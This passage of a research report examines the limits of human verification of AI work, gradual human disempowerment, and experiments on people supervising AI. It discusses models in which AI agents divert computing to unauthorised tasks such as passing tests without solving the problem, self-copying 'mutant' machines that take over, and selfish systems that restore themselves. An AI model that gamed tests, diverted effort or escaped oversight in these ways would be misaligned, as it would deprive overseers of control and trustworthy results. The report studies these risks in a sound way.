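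The evidence for these effects is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where firms used AI mainly to replace work, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where AI assisted people. These figures support the first step of the argument, that junior jobs disappear, but they cannot show whether future senior staff will be worse at checking.

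Existing experts may also lose skill without practice, as Bainbridge warned. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, recommends that overseers regularly work without the system, as pilots do, and be tested on whether they can still override it. The article doesn't measure skill loss, and direct studies of people who oversee AI are scarce. A bank could collect such evidence cheaply by having officers decide some of the sampled files before they see the system's answer. The officers would get practice, and the bank would learn each year whether their unaided judgement was getting worse.

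### Is unchecked work worthless?

The model's most alarming conclusions depend on the strong assumption that agents' work adds to valid output only if people can afford to verify it. The rest adds nothing, and the part that pursues the wrong goals drains resources from the economy. If every one of the hypothetical bank's 20,000 decisions cost more to review than the bank would pay, the agents' valid output in the model would be zero, even though 19,800 of the decisions were right.

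Without this assumption, human checking capacity no longer limits what the economy can produce. The paper's "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while real value collapses, also becomes much less likely, because it would require most unchecked work to be bad. Other conclusions still hold, including that firms have reason to skip checks when someone else bears the losses and that people learn less when machines do the routine work.

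In Pinter's rival model, an AI agent diverts only part of its computing capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it, and the rest stays useful. Firms can pay for verification, which makes diversion less rewarding, and they don't necessarily buy too little of it. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete harder for employees, and higher wages reduce the return each owner expected. If diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms at once, verification has a further benefit. That benefit may not outweigh the wage effect, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification does then raise welfare.

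The best recent data on review come from software, where programmers normally check each other's proposed changes before adding them to a product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed changes rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval, after adjusting for their size and author.

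Other studies of software had similar results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines of changed code had roughly halved since early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted open-source changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

The company that He and colleagues studied did not visibly suffer from unchecked work. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely to precede a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against the assumption that unchecked work is worthless, but it is not decisive. Automated reviewers were examining most of the code, and these measures would miss hidden defects that take years to cause trouble, which are the ones Catalini and colleagues worry about. Finance is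 also a harder case, because a programmer can often reverse a bad change the same day, while a bank may discover a bad loan only when the borrower stops paying.

### Letting AI check AI

The company responded to its reviewers' overload by using more AI. Catalini and colleagues expect firms everywhere to do the same, because the cost of an AI check falls with the cost of computing. They argue that this creates false confidence, since a checker built like the agent will miss the same errors. In their model, AI checking makes the share of work that is verified look adequate while the agents drift further from what people want.

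There is good evidence that AI systems share some blind spots. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a review of research, reports that models from different companies make correlated errors and that AI judges prefer their own output. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a method that runs a task ten times and then challenges the answers that all the runs agree on. Some errors shared by all ten runs still survived, including some where the runs chose the right quantity but used the wrong period or definition. A lender could make the same mistake by using profit from the wrong year.

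However, AI models do not share all their blind spots. In a worked example in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Anthropic's Claude developed an economic theory, and an OpenAI model that tried to refute it found three false claims that Claude had presented as results. One example does not show how often such checks succeed, but it rules out the claim that they always fail.

An AI checker can still be worthwhile if it shares some of the agents' blind spots. Suppose the invented bank's checker catches 90% of ordinary errors, but half of the 200 daily errors fall in a blind spot it shares with the agents. It misses all 100 of those and 10 of the others, so 110 remain. With one model, the *VeriHarness* method cost $1.44 per task. At that price, the checker would pay for itself on any decision where an error costs more than $320, while a human reviewer would do so only where an error costs more than $1,000.

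This checker is useful as an addition to human review, but if it replaced the reviewers, it would let through 110 errors a day instead of 80 and save the bank $91,200 a day. The bank would therefore replace its reviewers unless an error cost it more than about $3,040. If the bank used the checker first, people would have fewer errors left to find, and human review would be worth its cost only if an error cost more than about $1,800. Cost alone can therefore lead a bank to drop human review, even when the AI checker has serious blind spots.

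An AI check also has to lead to a correction. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents on computer tasks. The agents checked their own work more than 99% of the time, and when a check reported an error, it was right in about 93% of cases. But many errors went unnoticed, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they correctly identified. AI review has also not clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers so far. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people, 82% had used AI to review code, but these users did not report less difficulty with the volume of reviews. This may be because the most overloaded teams were the most eager to adopt it.

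### Sampling and easier checks

Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will have to check samples. Checking a sample corrects few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how common they are. One day's 5% sample at the invented bank would contain about 10 errors and could easily contain 5 or 15. The samples from 20 working days would put the error rate between roughly 0.86% and 1.14%, provided the reviewers recognised every error. Reviewers miss some errors, so the bank could plant files with known mistakes to find out how many.

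A bank can also choose which files to check. If it could identify the riskiest 5% of files, and these contained 40% of the errors, the same 12 or 13 people would see 80 errors a day instead of the 10 they would see in a random sample. The bank would still need some random checks, because otherwise nobody would see the errors in categories it considered safe.

Sampling is weaker as a deterrent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) notes that checking only some of the time saves money but makes a contract harder to enforce, since the other side may cut corners when it expects few checks. Suppose an outside company runs the bank's agents and could save money by using a cheaper model. If the bank checks 5% of decisions and recognises 60% of the bad ones it checks, it detects 3% of all bad decisions. To deter the company from using the cheaper model, the penalty for each bad decision detected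 would have to be more than 33 times what the company saves on a bad decision.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, so checking them adds almost no work. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can verify without knowing how the machine found them. In banking, a program can confirm that a ledger balances, however complicated the work behind it. But how much easier checking is depends on the task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts matching two strands of DNA, which can be checked letter by letter, with calculating the resistance of an electrical network, where models checking an answer had to rebuild much of the solution and made systematic errors. Finding what to check can also take most of the effort. In experiments on published economic theory, *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) found that AI made it easier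 to test a suspected flaw but did not locate the flaw.

A loan decision contains both kinds of task. Software can check the profit figure in a credit proposal against the accounts in seconds, but no quick check can settle whether customers will still want the bakery's bread in three years. A bank could fully automate the comparison with the accounts and leave its officers' six minutes for judging future demand.

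### Who pays for the errors

Cheaper checks help only if the bank has a reason to use them, such as having to answer for the results. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that agents make it cheaper to combine services from separate suppliers, but that this draws fewer customers away from a single integrated provider when the combined work is costly to verify. Better evaluation tools should reduce that obstacle. Catalini and colleagues instead expect many firms to use agents anyway and skip the checks they cannot afford. Which of these a firm does probably depends on who bears the loss when the work is wrong. A company that buys a faulty tax return has to answer for it, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a loan passes most of the loss to the applicant.

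Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank $1,500 in lost profit and the bakery $10,000. With an error rate of 0.1% and a 60% chance of catching the error, a $6 review prevents an average loss of 90 cents for the bank and $6.90 for the bank and the bakery combined. The review is worth doing, but the bank won't pay for it unless the law makes the bank liable for the bakery's loss. In the Catalini model, too, liability raises the verification budget and moves tasks out of the runaway risk zone. Competition between lenders could push the budget back down if some of them escape liability.

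Insurance could turn this liability into a regular expense. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to start selling guaranteed results, with compensation when an agent fails. A company that gave such a guarantee would have to measure how often its agents fail, and would profit from finding cheaper ways to catch errors. They warn that only a few companies may have enough capital and expert reviewers to do this. Failures with a shared cause would be especially hard to insure, because the claims would all arrive together. Insurance and liability, like appeals, fail when applicants never learn of the error.

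## The argument that competition will remove people from economic control

A bank that saves money by no longer checking its AI system's decisions can start checking them again later, but if its competitors have stopped too, its costs will then be higher than theirs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such competitive pressures could cause people to slowly lose control of the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, because managers, officials and customers would keep choosing what works best for them, and together these choices would gradually reduce people's influence.

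### The argument in five steps

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's labour, spending, taxes and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Firms and states that keep people in these roles lose ground to those that do not.
4. People's influence over the economy, the state and culture falls together, because power in one of them helps to win power in the others.
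5. By the time the loss is obvious, people no longer have the means to reverse it.

People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

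The paper describes two ways people could lose economic influence. In relative disempowerment, they could still live well because investments or government payments keep their incomes up, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### From a loan officer's job to a citizen's vote

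If a loan officer spends ten hours on the bakery's €40,000 loan at €40 an hour, the review costs the bank €400. A rival whose AI system decides alone could cut its interest rate from 8% to about 7.65% and make the same profit. The bakery will probably choose the cheaper loan, and the first bank will have to cut its officers' hours or lose customers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources. They add that a firm can copy software at once, while training an expert takes years, and that employing people brings payroll taxes and labour rules that mostly do not apply to AI. Expectations can speed up the change. Students who expect banks to automate lending will not train as loan officers, and banks that expect the same will not hire trainees, so those banks will be short of loan officers even if the technology disappoints.

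As wages shrink, the state depends less on them for revenue. In a hypothetical country, national income is 100 units, of which 60 are wages and 40 are profits. The state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects 18 units from wages and 8 from profits. Years later, AI has doubled national income to 200, but wages have fallen to 20 and profits have risen to 180. At the same tax rates, the state now collects 6 from wages and 36 from profits. Its revenue has grown from 26 to 42, while the share that comes from wages has dropped from 69% to 14%.

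A government that depends on taxing wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, and it has to worry about strikes. Both pressures weaken when most revenue comes from AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. If the government shares out the new wealth, people come to depend on it for their income, which gives the state leverage over them. AI-run surveillance and policing could also make protest less effective.

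*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it. It lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, although both governments have spent oil money on public jobs and services. These countries are better evidence that a state can make its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the tax base. That fits the paper's advice that governments pass the tax before they lose their reasons to.

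Voters' leverage also does not depend only on the taxes they pay. Politicians seek pensioners' votes even though pensioners pay little tax on wages. However, pensioners vote alongside a large working population, and no democracy has yet operated with hardly any workers.

### Three separate claims

The argument combines three claims, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

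| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Firms will delegate | AI does the work at lower cost for the same result, and neither the law nor customers make firms keep people |
| Delegation will end human control | Owners, voters and officials can no longer get AI systems, or the people who run them, to serve their interests |
| The loss will be irreversible | People have no realistic way to regain influence, even after they notice the loss |

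### Why firms and boards might delegate

Competition removes people only where their work costs more than it saves. If the officer's ten hours save the bank more than 1% of the loan on average, the automated rival loses money.

A person can also be good at catching errors and still be the wrong one to decide last. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which a decision passes along a chain, and each member may correct an error or introduce one. The member with the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced should go last. Suppose a loan officer corrects 60% of bad decisions and spoils 2% of good ones, a ratio of 30. An AI system that corrects only 45% but spoils 1% has a ratio of 45, so it should decide last. Hadfield and Koh think the best final decision-makers today are probably human, but they don't think this is inevitable.

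AI companies may be an early case of near-total delegation. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how these companies are giving their own research and development to AI agents. As agents take on more tasks, the tasks still done by people become bottlenecks. The researchers expect competition to push companies to hand those over too, including safety assessments and decisions to release a model. Their forecast concerns an industry that can test much of its work far sooner than a lender can.

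Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, and other US states have similar rules. Even so, Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that directors' oversight of many tasks will become redundant. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware court decision, directors of a large company may need to make sure that it monitors its own compliance with the law. Fagan imagines a company whose software prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes, and whose board must decide whether human specialists should double-check the updates. If the software is better than the specialists, Fagan thinks the directors could do their duty by making sure that it stays better, which might take no more than confirming that the company has updated it.

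The comparison with a spreadsheet works for tasks with a definite right answer, but a board would need years of results, and someone competent to judge them, to know whether an AI monitor notices bad loans better than people do. Fagan also accepts that companies still need managers' discretion, because some changes are impossible to foresee. If the trend continues as Fagan expects, the law could leave human directors with formal authority over a company while machines do the real monitoring.

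Customers may slow the removal of people by paying for human accountability. The bakery's owner might accept the higher interest rate to have a loan officer who will listen after a bad winter. Fagan answers that firms can split a service into parts. Software can do most of the work by preparing a tax return, while a person helps the customer if the tax office audits it. Insurers could encourage more human involvement by charging lower premiums to banks whose officers really review loans, but they would have reason to do so only if the reviews reduced claims.

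### Owners and voters with obedient AI

If firms delegate nearly everything to AI, people may stop earning wages. Tom Davidson accepts this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but points out that some people will still own the companies and the AI systems. If AI does what its owners ask, they can have it invest for them and warn them of threats to their position. Competition may push them to let AI make money without supervision, but Davidson sees no reason it would push them to let AI keep the money. It is more likely that a few people will end up with most of the power. Davidson guesses that if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, everyone losing power anyway is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

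In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces property rights. Another co-author added that people who lose their savings can live on their wages, but have nothing to fall back on if they have no wages either. Kulveit also doubted that a formal position would keep its value. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Similarly, a ministry's AI system might serve the ministry as an institution and leave the minister to rubber-stamp its decisions.

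One reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed. The example of kings shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. But kings lost their power to other people who fought for it, so the example is weaker evidence that power could gradually pass to software that is not seeking it.

Davidson also asked why economic, political and cultural influence would not reinforce each other in people's favour, since people now have all three. A co-author answered that the process could go either way. People might accept a bargain that makes them rich for a century and then leaves their property to AI, and everyone who accepts it pressures their rivals to do the same. Davidson was more persuaded by a version of the argument in which AI serves people's interests imperfectly, without seeking power, and competition still rewards those who use it.

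The two sides disagree more about whether owners would keep control than about whether ordinary voters would. A shareholder can give instructions to an obedient AI system, but a former loan officer with no shares has to rely mostly on voting. Davidson agrees that governments would have less incentive to look after people whose labour they no longer need.

### Formal models of human control

Three formal models make the conditions for keeping control more precise. In the model by Pinter, where AI agents divert some computing capacity from their firms' work, prices partly restrain them. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, and because the agents care partly about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every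 firm. An agent compares two quantities:

Return to useful work = (1 − q + ρq) × extra profit

Return to diversion = extra reward from the unauthorised task

q is the probability of the common loss and ρ is the share of income that survives it. If ρ is 0.5 and q rises from 2% to 30%, the multiplier on profit falls from 0.99 to 0.85, while the reward from diversion stays the same. Agents then divert more, which raises q further. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

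Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion. These estimates are guesses from the kind of system under study, so they illustrate Pinter's model but don't test it. The restraint also works by lowering wages, so it offers little reassurance about workers' leverage.

In their survey, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest. If the market cannot perfectly distinguish mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero in every stable outcome.

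Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when natural selection would favour AI systems that help people. Systems that share the same software can fail together, and people can choose which ones to restore. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this might favour helpful systems. In a normal year, each helpful system leaves two copies and each selfish one leaves three. In one year out of five, a fault stops them all and people restore only the helpful ones. A family of purely selfish systems dies out in its first bad year, and a family grows fastest in the long run if 60% of its members are helpful. The best share of helpful systems falls to zero if half of the selfish ones also return, either because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves.

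In this model, AI therefore continues to help people only while it depends on them and they can tell which systems deserve restoring. The measurability gap would make those systems harder to identify. Lo and Zhao add that evaluating AI systems costs money while everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Their model covers whole populations over many generations and does not include institutions such as banks or parliaments, but a company deciding which AI supplier to return to after an outage faces a similar choice.

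### Rules that bind every competitor

A law that requires every firm to keep people in these decisions can remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so. If every lender has to pay an officer €400 to review a bakery's loan, none of them loses business to the others, and borrowers pay about a third of a percentage point more. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list mandatory human oversight, limits on AI ownership of assets and taxes on AI revenue among the possible remedies. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it, for example by having officers approve loans without reviewing them.

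Competition between states is harder to regulate. A government that relies on people for defence, economic planning or regulation may fall behind one that gives more power to AI, and its laws do not apply to a foreign army. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that keeping people in control depends on international coordination. National rules could still last a long time for some economic decisions, such as lending to small businesses, because a small bakery cannot easily borrow abroad. Rules on trading are easier to avoid because an investment fund can move its trading to another country.

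Even a rule that everyone obeys can do harm if it targets the wrong activity. In Pinter's one-industry model, investors ignore the risk that their AI capacity creates for others, and under some conditions a small coordinated cut makes people better off. In a two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, because investment in each industry changes how agents in the other behave.

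In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes it worse. People who expect to lose influence may form coalitions and demand new policies, and warnings about AI can provoke resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Neither paper shows whether resistance or corporate influence would prevail. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast, although the competitive pressure would remain.

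For Hadfield and Koh, the outcome depends on the choice of institutions. One option is to register every AI agent that makes contracts to a person or company legally accountable for its actions. But few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent. Another option is to make agents legal persons with their own assets, which a court could seize to pay damages. Governments could also license agents for work in areas such as law and finance, much as they license human professionals.

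Giving AI agents their own legal form might speed up the loss of human control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation for these agents, responds that AI will become an important part of the economy anyway and that some kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. Legal personhood could therefore help people harmed by an agent get compensation without giving voters more influence.

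Agents with no identifiable owner would also be hard to tax. In Fagan's example, a tax-filing program whose owner nobody can trace pays no tax and undercuts its competitors, so the state loses more revenue the more the program succeeds. Fagan proposes that the first person to take control of such a program should own it, and that the government should pay a bounty if the program is not otherwise worth claiming.

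### Central banks and the power to take control back

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI or temporarily delegating to it is not enough.

Independent central banks show that a society can delegate powerful economic decisions without permanently losing control of them. An OECD study of its members' constitutions describes an arrangement in which the government can set the objectives of monetary policy and the bank pursues them without interference. Van ’t Klooster argues in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that governments may in principle delegate even political choices to unelected experts, as long as this serves the government's ultimate economic aims.

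Some governments also keep a power to overrule the central bank. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) compares the American and British versions. Australia tried and failed to abolish its override. *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris) opposes greater independence there because setting interest rates involves large trade-offs between groups of people, such as accepting fewer jobs in return for stable prices.

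The power to take back such decisions can be weaker than it looks. *Central Banks*, a chapter in a handbook of constitutional theory, reports that at least 78 national constitutions refer to the central bank's status. Central bankers typically have long, fixed terms and very general mandates, and only serious misconduct can justify dismissing them.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation to a central bank works because legislators and voters can monitor it, judge its performance and withdraw its powers. But a far more capable AI system might understand them much better than they understand it. Central banks are also an unusually favourable case for delegation, because anyone can read the inflation figures and other economists could replace the rate-setting committee. After years of leaving the job to AI, economists might no longer be able to take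 over.

Taking back control could also be too disruptive to attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a future in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. Davidson replies to such worries that gradual change gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would become less able to respond during that time.

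To give some warning, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI spends without supervision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous agents. Such a team's work may stop reflecting human values even though a person is still involved, and these figures could miss that change. They also wouldn't show whether people could take decisions back from AI. A government could test this by having officials run a benefits office without its AI system for one week a year.

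## Laboratory experiments on people supervising AI

Hundreds of experiments have compared people who use AI for a task with people who do the same task alone. The largest review so far, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, which researchers call augmentation. For 171 of the results, the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself. In those, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, so they did not achieve synergy, which means outperforming both.

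The review expresses these differences as g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, adjusted slightly for small samples. Suppose loan officers working alone judge an average of 70 files out of 100 correctly, with a spread of 10. The review's g of 0.53 for augmentation would mean that officers with AI get about 75 right. Its g of −0.35 for synergy would mean that they get 3.5 fewer right than the officers alone or the AI alone, whichever does better.

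An earlier review by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the lack of synergy is probably not specific to one generation of systems.

People sometimes performed better than the AI, so the negative figure does not mean that firms should always remove people. The test is also a little harsh, because the better of two measured averages is sometimes just the luckier one, and because a bank choosing between its officers and a new system does not know in advance which will do better.

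An average is also a poor guide to any particular lending desk, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. People gained most from AI when the AI alone was better than they were. Augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. These comparisons were exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

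AI agents did most of the reviewing. OpenAI models searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An Anthropic model then audited separate samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among those it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different companies may still make similar errors. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains from AI, which could mean that some with disappointing results were not published.

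### Trusting AI too much or too little

A person who supervises an AI system can accept its wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject its right ones (under-reliance). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to over-reliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was there. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on human judgement even when the algorithm is more accurate, leads to under-reliance.

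*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. It concluded that automation bias and the opposite tendency, rejecting good AI recommendations, may need different remedies. A bank that frightens its officers with stories of AI errors might therefore lead them to override more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

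The share of recommendations that people accept cannot show whether they are accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, nor can it prove rubber-stamping. The better test is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

Both mistakes can happen when people give good and bad advice roughly the same weight. Suppose a loan officer puts a bakery's risk of default at 10% and the bank's system puts it at 4%. An officer who always settles on the midpoint, here 7%, will rely too little on an excellent system and too much on a poor one. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Balakrishnan and others showing that the weight people give an algorithm's forecast depends only weakly on whether the algorithm is better informed than they are.

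Choi and colleagues tested 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the choice. Good performance earned a bonus. Half saw an aggressive portfolio and half a conservative one, which two OpenAI models had produced from identical information.

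Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. The aggressive advice raised expected returns and risk, but made no detectable difference to return per unit of risk. Although participants made the final decisions, the risk they took depended partly on which model had advised them.

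### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The theory of falling effort predicts that people will check less carefully as a system improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters for what looked like an hour of ordinary freelance work. They charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy. Each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct.

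Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from a system that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate their system was. The recruiters judged twelve practice applications with feedback, then the remaining 32 without it. The table gives the estimates adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Recruiters' AI system | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
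|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent about eleven seconds less on each application than those with the 75% system, a statistically clear difference. The evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was 0.2 points, at the border of statistical significance. The two groups also read slightly different descriptions of their systems, such as "very well" instead of "well", so the wording may have mattered as much as the accuracy figure.

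Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. Collins also notes that the 85% system would have done better without recruiters. They lowered its accuracy to about 74%, so in every hundred applications they must have introduced about eleven more errors than they corrected. Recruiters with the near-perfect system still rejected about 15% of its advice. Recruiters with the 85% system spent no longer on each file than those without AI, but did not trust the system enough to benefit from its accuracy.

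A firm should therefore not buy a worse system because of this experiment. It might still want to track how long its reviewers spend on each file, because review time changed more clearly than anything else.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

Overseers are supposed to protect fairness as well as accuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

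The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. In the hiring version, applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In the lending version, they received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if that person had completed more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

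The professionals took little notice of either system. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. However, the researchers built the models from the same applicants without a separate test set, which may have made the advice look better than it was.

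This distrust did not protect applicants from the generic system, which was discriminatory. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into a preference for men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. Recommendations can thus shift the overall pattern of decisions even when people reject many of them. The professionals' own preferences influenced their decisions about as much with AI as without it, so the fair system did not cancel its users' prejudices.

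The professionals had the authority to reject discriminatory advice, and the warning told them what was wrong with it, but they had no reason to act because their pay depended on picking the applicant who would perform best. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on whether past decisions had been right and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, calls for more than human checks on AI suggestions.

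### Fact-checkers who overrate themselves

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues helps explain why people fail to benefit from a good system. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win another $20. The economists used the results to design several arrangements, which they tested that September on about 2,000 other people.

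| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three broad levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its help | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI produced a small synergy, 1.6 percentage points above the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. This agrees with the review's finding that dividing the work is associated with better results. A lender with a similar system would gain more from sending the right files to its officers than from improving how it shows them the AI's advice. However, the gain from involving people depends on the system, and the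 economists later estimated that it almost disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The participants' main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The economists estimate that people who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would have been 2.2 points more accurate. By their estimate, removing overconfidence alone would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and removing only the neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by just 0.1.

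Earlier research found the reverse among professional radiologists, who judged their own abilities fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own skill but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, experienced loan officers may mostly need to see how well the system has performed, and new ones may need to see how well they have performed themselves.

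The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI's estimates were more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. This only modestly reduced the quality of their own judgement. Hiding the AI's estimates to keep people alert would have lowered accuracy overall.

### What makes people review better

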